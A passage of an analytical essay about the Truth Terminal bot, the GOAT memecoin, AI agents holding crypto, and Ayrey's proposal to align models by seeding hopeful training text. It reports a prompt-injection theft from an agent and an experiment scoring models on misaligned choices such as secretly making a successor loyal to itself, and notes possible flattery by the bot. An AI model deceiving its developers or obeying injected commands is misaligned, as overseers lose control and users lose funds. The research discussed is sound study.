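The words probably did cause a good part of them. GOAT took its name from a post, and its jump after the endorsement is hard to explain otherwise. But the coin had already risen ninetyfold in a day, so it might have kept rising for a while anyway.

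There is much less evidence that Truth Terminal had an aim. It did promise its followers that it would "make you all rich", and it had asked Andreessen for money in July, but language models normally talk about money when the people around them do. Evidence of a plan would be something like the account changing tactics when one approach failed to bring in tokens. The Information reports that the account promoted GOAT without prompting from Ayrey, which may well be true, but traders were prompting it constantly.

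Many of the donors were also trying to influence the model. They sent tokens to get an endorsement that would raise the value of the coins they had kept. The person with the microwave wanted the same thing but paid nothing. "Manipulation" is a better word for trying to get an endorsement by threatening to drop a language model in the bath.

The AI was more than an interchangeable mascot, and on this point the sceptics are wrong. BeInCrypto reports that when the account misspelled a word, traders doubted that an AI was really writing, and GOAT fell from $0.40 to $0.20 in a day. With about a billion coins, that is a loss of $200 million in market capitalisation. Ayrey explained that Truth Terminal's spelling got worse the longer it read X, because it began to imitate what it saw there. The price recovered to $0.33. Other news may have contributed to the swing, but it suggests that traders valued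 the joke more because a machine had come up with it.

Ayrey's own answer is less definite. He had named three candidates to Agnew: the model, the ideas and the bot he helped to run. He was inclined to credit the ideas, which had given people an urge to make coins out of them. "We don't have our memes. Our memes have us," he said. This contradicts the endorsement, in which Truth Terminal had told its followers that "you own your memes, your memes don't own you".

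The bot is the best answer to who wrote the posts, since it includes Ayrey's choices as well as the model's wording. But it doesn't account for the coin, which people outside his control created. Treating the ideas as the agent covers everything but explains little. Goatse had circulated for more than two decades without making anyone a crypto millionaire, so the explanation has to be what was new: a bot promoting the meme and a market where anyone could turn a phrase into a coin for $2. Agnew suggested that groups produce agency together. This describes the episode well enough, but it would be a poor basis for assigning responsibility if, say, a buyer lost their savings. That responsibility depends on who issued the coin, who promoted it and who controlled the wallet.

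### Contagion with a commission

The same sequence tests Ayrey's idea of memetic contagion. People produced the goatse photograph, two instances of Claude wrote the gospel, and Truth Terminal came up with the name Goatseus Maximus. Ayrey selected and published the gospel, a stranger gave the name to a coin, and traders spread the coin. Models therefore made two of the important changes to the meme, but people did nearly all the spreading.

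The meme also lost most of its content as it spread to traders. The gospel had a loose doctrine about the sacred and the profane, but traders needed only a ticker and a rising price. CoinDesk had to explain to its readers that GOAT was not about the animal. CoinMarketCap listed about 76,000 holders in April 2026, but that number doesn't measure belief in the religion, since many of them may have kept their coins only because they weren't worth selling.

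The comparison with disease also fails because people who owned GOAT profited when newcomers bought it, whereas people with a cold gain nothing by infecting others. A better comparison for the traders would be salespeople on commission. Ayrey recognised this incentive at the time. In Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?*, he describes the coin as creating "an extra incentive to spread a meme far and wide", even one as crude as goatse. The newsletter's writer thought that memecoins' ability to turn attention into money might interest AI companies, which attract plenty of attention but struggle to earn money from it. Showing that the idea was infectious in its own right would require finding people who spread the gospel but held no coins.

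In 2025, so-called spiral personas spread with no coin involved, as users copied these characters from one chatbot to another. Every transfer again involved a human decision, but the copying alone does not show how much of each character the users had written themselves.

Moltbook came closer to letting ideas spread among AIs without human involvement. *Meet Matt Schlicht, the man behind AI's latest Pandora's box* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes it as a social network where only AI agents may post. Schlicht launched it in late January 2026, after his agent had built it on his instructions, and more than 10,000 agents joined within two days. Some of them appeared to be inventing a religion. Agents on Moltbook could read and repeat each other's ideas without a person copying anything, which the Infinite Backrooms had allowed only within a single conversation.

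It is uncertain how much people steered the agents on Moltbook. Petar Radanliev, an AI and security researcher at Oxford, called it misleading to regard the agents as autonomous, since people still had to tell them what to do. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI who was enthusiastic at first, later accepted that many posts might be fake. The programmer Simon Willison thought the agents' talk of consciousness came from science fiction in their training data, which would mean that human writing influenced them but not that their owners steered them. David Holtz of Columbia University estimated that 93.5 per cent of the agents' remarks received no reply. This makes it less likely that ideas spread from agent to agent, although an agent might read a post and reuse it elsewhere without replying.

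### Imitators with wallets of their own

Zerebro, an imitator of Truth Terminal, is the clearest case of ideas passing from the backrooms into another developer's model. In *Memes, Markets, and Machines*, Yu (2024) reports fine-tuning Zerebro partly on conversations copied from Ayrey's website. Yu treats GOAT as an example of hyperstition, a story that helps make itself true, and wanted Zerebro to produce the same effect more directly.

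Zerebro was supposed to create its coin itself, whereas a stranger had created GOAT. Its developers gave it a Solana wallet with enough money for transaction fees and a program that let it operate a computer. By Yu's account, it then opened Pump.fun, filled in the coin's name, symbol and other details, and submitted the transaction. It later advertised the coin on several social networks, and the coin's market capitalisation reached $13 million.

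If this is accurate, Zerebro did more on its own than Truth Terminal ever did, although people chose the task and provided the tools. Yu attributes the price to viral memes, psychological anchoring and an engaged community, but did not measure them separately. Buyers may just as well have hoped for another GOAT, whose market value had risen to hundreds of millions of dollars that month.

Researchers have since cited Truth Terminal as the leading example of an agent with money. Marino and Juels (2025) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that cryptocurrency makes harmful agents harder to stop because no bank can freeze the funds or reverse a payment, the owner of an address can stay hidden, and a smart contract (a program stored on a blockchain) can pay accomplices automatically. They write that Truth Terminal "was given a crypto wallet"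 containing GOAT and raised its value to more than $1 million "via promotion".

This summary is accurate about the promotion and roughly right about the paper value. It omits the stranger who made the coin, the traders who brought it to the model's attention and Ayrey's control of the wallet. More seriously, Marino and Juels then attribute the appeal of agents "like ToT" (Terminal of Truths, the account's display name) to their ability to monitor prices and carry out financial strategies faster than people can. Nothing in the record shows Truth Terminal doing either, and in mid-October 2024 Ayrey was still planning to let it see its own balance.

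Their argument does not depend on this example, and they have better ones in which the software itself moved the money. An agent called AIxbt sent an attacker $100,000 worth of the cryptocurrency ether after the attacker slipped it a malicious command. Another, Lobstar Wilde, tried to tip somebody $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. Marino and Juels suggest safeguards for such agents, including wallets that require a human signature. A required signature might have prevented both payments, but it would have made little difference to GOAT, where the model moved the market with a post and people already controlled the wallet.

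## Ayrey's alignment proposal: seeding the culture that AI learns from

Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals and behave in the ways people want. Most of it happens inside the companies that train the models. After the GOAT boom, Ayrey began arguing that people should work on the writing that models learn from, so that later models would learn better behavior. His argument depends on hyperstition, the idea that a story can help make itself true.

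The word "hyperstition" combines "hype" and "superstition". It comes from the circle of the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), a group at the University of Warwick founded by the philosophers Nick Land and Sadie Plant and active from about 1993 to 2003. In a passage from 2015 that Shanahan and Singler quote, Land defines hyperstition as "a positive feedback circuit including culture as a component". Unlike a superstition, which is merely a false belief, a hyperstition helps to cause what it describes. Land's example is the economy, where confidence improves business and a lack of confidence harms it.

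The CCRU's website listed four characteristics of hyperstition. It is a piece of culture that makes itself real, a fiction that works as a time-travelling device, an intensifier of coincidences, and a "Call to the Old Ones" (a reference to the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft). Ayrey's argument depends only on the first, which is an ordinary self-fulfilling prophecy, like a rumour that ruins a sound bank by prompting its customers to withdraw their money.

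Ayrey's hopes are very different from Land's. He wants to use the same mechanism for people's benefit, while in Land's work humanity is secondary to an inhuman intelligence that capitalism is producing. The philosopher Simon O'Sullivan calls Land a traitor for taking that intelligence's side.

### Two ways for a story to come true

Traders bought the memecoin GOAT because they expected others to buy it, and the rising price made Truth Terminal's prophecy more convincing. The same process worked in reverse when traders stopped expecting new buyers, and the price collapsed. Shanahan and Singler call the episode "a vivid illustration of the power of hyperstition", but they chose this example after it had succeeded. A fair test would also count the thousands of other memecoins that promoters based on Truth Terminal.

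A story about AI can also come true through training data. Shanahan and Singler describe this loop under the heading "Alignment Through Hyperstition":

1. Developers train a model on text that includes stories about AI, which supply the AI characters it can play.
2. Users bring out those characters in conversation, and many turn out to be benevolent.
3. People post the conversations online, along with new fiction about benevolent AI.
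4. Developers collect this material for their next training set, and the next model leans further towards benevolent characters.

This doesn't require anyone to believe the stories, because a model trained on a thousand stories in which an AI accepts being switched off can predict what such an AI would do even if every reader took them for fantasy. But each round takes as long as building a new model, whereas GOAT's rounds took minutes.

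Shanahan and Singler offer their own conversations as evidence that models already lean towards benevolent roles. In one, Claude imagined becoming a "digital bodhisattva" who guides humanity to enlightenment. But Anthropic had already fine-tuned Claude, so its benevolence may come more from that training than from the stories. Anthropic did not answer Shanahan and Singler's questions about whether the training covered consciousness and the philosophy of mind.

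### The argument for hopeful text

Truth Terminal is the best argument for Ayrey's proposal. One man with a free model and a bug in his code produced a character that no large company would have released. A company can restrict its own products, but once it has published a model's parameters, anyone can retrain the model, so rules inside a few laboratories cannot cover every AI system. Changing the text that all these systems learn from could, at least in principle, influence even the ones outside those laboratories' control.

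Ayrey told Agnew that people would have to align "the entire ecosystem that produces the data sets". As he put it, "The memes we put out into the world today become tomorrow's souls." If much of the writing about AI concerns machines that deceive and kill, every developer starts with a model that has learned to associate AI with that behavior, and has to correct it afterwards. Better writing about AI would give every developer, including careless ones, a better model to start from.

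Ayrey wanted "several trillion really aspirational tokens" in circulation. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes, and each averages about three quarters of an English word. Three trillion tokens would fill about 25 million books of 90,000 words each, so models would have to write nearly all of the text. Pirate Wires reports that researchers at Ayrey's laboratory, Upward Spiral, were already creating training data by prompting models to describe futures in which AI neither ruins the planet nor kills people.

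Ayrey said he planned to "spam" future data sets, but publishing text does not ensure that models will be trained on it. Developers filter what they collect, and trillions of words of machine-written optimism would look much like the junk they try to remove.

### An experiment with good and bad AI stories

Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the central claim directly in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied only the text about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other. These documents were written as news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts, science fiction and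 film plots.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 came from textbooks, and no documents matched them. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any fine-tuning.

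| Text about AI in the training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, even on questions that the documents had not covered. The bad examples raised the share of misaligned choices only from 45 to 51 per cent, and the rise disappeared on the textbook questions. Random choices would be misaligned 50 per cent of the time, so the model trained on the bad examples was choosing more or less at random, and the model trained on ordinary text was not far from it. Tice and colleagues call the harmful version of the loop "self-fulfilling misalignment", which is a strong term for such a small effect.

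The filtered model is more relevant to Ayrey's worry about existing culture, because its result concerns text about AI that people wrote for their own reasons. With most of that text removed, the model made misaligned choices 14 percentage points less often. But the filter removed general discussion of AI as well as text about evil robots, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from removing the text about evil robots. Together, the removed text made up about 9 per cent of the main training text.

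Fine-tuning did not erase the differences. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same fine-tuning, which included safety examples, and then instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for the model whose training text included good examples. Adding such examples lowered average scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

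Ayrey's trillions of tokens may be far more than the method needs. The model given good examples saw about 5.5 billion tokens of them. Another version saw only 500 million, in the last 1 per cent of its training before fine-tuning, and did nearly as well afterwards (15.2 per cent misaligned choices, against 13.2). Nobody knows yet whether the amount or the proportion of good examples matters. One per cent of a 30-trillion-token training set would be 300 billion tokens, much closer to Ayrey's scale.

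Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models are small and cannot carry out long tasks, so the test measures which action a model picks from a pair, not what it would do with real tools. They could afford only one training run for each condition. They also left out reinforcement learning, which leading companies now use heavily and which might weaken or remove the effect.

Good examples did not protect the models against emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that narrow fine-tuning can cause. This matters particularly for Ayrey's proposal because he argued that changing the shared text would reach models that strangers later retrain. The result suggests that earlier training on hopeful text might not have protected Truth Terminal from the effects of its fine-tuning data.

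The experiment also differs from the proposal because Tice and colleagues put their documents directly into the training set, which a developer can do but a member of the public cannot. Their results are a good reason for a large laboratory to write stories about well-behaved AI, but a much weaker reason to post such stories online and hope that someone collects them for training.

Outsiders can still contribute by working with developers. A group named Hyperstition supplied hundreds of thousands of stories for part of the project, and Tice and colleagues list Janus, who had explored Claude in the same circle as Ayrey, among the writers who influenced them. A similar project, Synthetic Persona Pretraining, has released models of up to 3 billion parameters on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, together with the text used to give them a persona before fine-tuning. Felix Binder, an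 alignment researcher at Meta, also lists an interest in intervening early in training to shape a model's values and identity in his MATS profile. If the large companies adopt the method, Ayrey's idea will have succeeded, though he wanted to depend less on those companies.

### The Waluigi effect

People have long worried that a training set full of kindly AIs could backfire. In a 2023 LessWrong post, Cleo Nardo described the "Waluigi effect", named after Luigi's trickster rival in the Mario video games. A model given a full description of a good character can work out the opposite character by reversing the values. The model might then slip into the opposite role, or a user might push it there. Shanahan and Singler connect this with enantiodromia, the supposed tendency of things to turn into their opposites, which they trace back through Jung and Nietzsche to Heraclitus.

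Tice and colleagues found no such reversal. Misaligned choices by the model trained with good examples rose slightly during fine-tuning, which they attributed to safety examples that covered other dangers, such as toxic language. The model still did far better than the one trained on ordinary text. But their questions were not designed to provoke the opposite character, as a determined user's would be.

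More surprisingly, after fine-tuning, the model trained on bad examples made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clear idea of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of that behaviour. Shanahan and Singler mention a similar argument, that a model able to play many characters, including tricksters, might be easier to steer towards benevolence. This could explain why some people who hope for kind AI still post sinister output from Claude.

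So what happens in the stories matters as well as their mood. Many of the experiment's good examples showed an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it, with reasons. A description of a happy future contains no such decision, so if Upward Spiral's stories are mostly about pleasant worlds, the experiment provides little evidence about whether they would work.

Ayrey asks for text that is "hugely diverse" and "highly novel" as well as hopeful, but his method makes variety difficult. The Infinite Backrooms often drifted to the same few spiritual themes, even though he was looking for novelty. Models asked for millions of hopeful futures would probably repeat themselves too. The obvious remedy is to include darker and odder material, as he did with Truth Terminal, but somebody would then have to decide how much of it is safe.

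### Many small AIs or a few large ones

The other half of Ayrey's plan, which he calls a "memetic theory of alignment", is to have many AI systems, with each community training its own on its writing and conversations. An indigenous group could train one on its stories and oral traditions, and the people of a region could train one to look after the local environment. Ayrey expects that enough of these systems would form a "thriving, diverse, digital mimetic biosphere" in which a single bad actor would find it harder to ruin everything. He thinks they would be safer together than "a couple of monoliths owned by big labs".

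A large laboratory can test a model before release, watch how people use it and withdraw it if something goes wrong. But a few of its employees choose the values for hundreds of millions of users, and a single mistake can affect all of them. Ayrey's plan would spread the power to choose those values among more people, who could also make mistakes.

Whether this helps depends on the threat. Suppose each community AI has a 1 per cent chance of turning out dangerous, independently of the others. With 100 of them, the chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the danger is propaganda, having many AIs helps because the others can argue back. They would be much less useful against an attack that has to succeed only once, such as the release of a pathogen.

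The comparison with a biosphere also assumes that the AIs really differ. Natural diversity protects against disease because a germ that kills one species often cannot infect another. Community AIs would probably be built on a handful of free base models, since few communities can afford to train their own. A flaw in one base model could then appear in every AI built on it, however different their stories.

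Somebody also has to choose the values the AI should learn. Pirate Wires reports that Upward Spiral's customers would decide what counts as a "positive" AI and would be able to see what goes into its training. It also reports that the laboratory generally favours respect for the earth's resources, human life, consent and collaboration. Most people would accept that list, but a customer might not, and then either the customer or the laboratory would have to give way. Members of an indigenous community may also disagree about which stories belong in the training data and who may share them. Tice and colleagues also leave open which values to choose, and note that people with bad aims could use their technique.

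### Upward Spiral and the sweeter Truth Terminal

Upward Spiral was meant to put the theory into practice. Pirate Wires described it in March 2025 as building a kind of boot camp where models would learn "pro-social" values, with Truth Terminal among the first to take part. The model talked in a forum with people who knew about AI consciousness research, child development or dream analysis, and with others who just wanted to chat about goatse. These conversations were supposed to influence the model as the crypto traders had, but in a better direction.

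According to Pirate Wires, the model became "sweet" and generous in many of these conversations, and repeatedly offered Ayrey all its memecoin money. This is weak evidence of better values. Truth Terminal had already asked Andreessen for a stipend for its creator in July 2024, so its generosity towards Ayrey began before the forum. Giving everything to the person who runs it also may not be a virtue in an AI system, and could be flattery. A useful test would ask the model the same questions before and after the training, without Ayrey choosing the answers. Upward Spiral does not appear to have published such a test.

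The laboratory's main software, Loria, is a framework in which people and several AI systems can talk and build up shared material. In July 2026, the directory entry *Truth Terminal* still listed Loria as in development, while the Truth Terminal model was live. The entry is not very reliable, since it dates the project to December 2023, before Claude 3 Opus existed. But it contains no sign of the "Cambrian explosion" of community AIs that Ayrey had predicted.

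### A foundation for a language model

Ayrey set up a foundation in January 2025. The crypto news site CoinGape reports that it was to hold the wallets and intellectual property associated with Truth Terminal, and that Ayrey had assembled a council of "highly ethical humans" to serve as the model's agents, advocates and training data. The council's role as training data follows from his theory that a model becomes like the people it talks to.

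ChainCatcher describes the foundation as a short-term solution and an autonomous Truth Terminal as the eventual goal. Pirate Wires calls the foundation a step towards legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name. Companies have legal personhood without being conscious, so Truth Terminal would not necessarily need feelings to qualify. For now, the foundation holds the rights, and if its human custodians ignored the model's requests, the model could not sue them.

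Full personhood would first require deciding what the person is. Truth Terminal consists of a set of parameters, the software around them, an account on X and Ayrey's choices among its outputs. He can retrain the model or replace it with one based on a newer Llama. A company survives a change of staff because the law treats it as separate from its employees, but nobody has said which part of Truth Terminal would have to stay the same for it to keep its property. A model that owned money could also make it harder for injured people to find someone to sue, unless the law kept its operators liable.

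Ayrey thinks treating the model with dignity is the right thing to do. He also sees it as "culture bombing the future", because later models may learn from the story of people who took in a badly behaved AI and helped it grow up. The foundation is therefore part of the same plan as the hopeful text. He hopes Truth Terminal will one day choose to invest in Upward Spiral and join its board.

People read the story long before any model trains on it, and it could mislead them. Ayrey warned Agnew of "a deep risk of people anthropomorphizing them and feeling like they have a soul". He thinks relationships with such systems are acceptable if people understand that they are talking to "a mirror of sorts". But a foundation, a council of advocates and a future board seat suggest otherwise to readers who have never heard of branch selection. Ayrey could reduce the risk by publishing the prompts, the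 discarded branches and the names of the people who approve each decision, though this would make the story somewhat less appealing.
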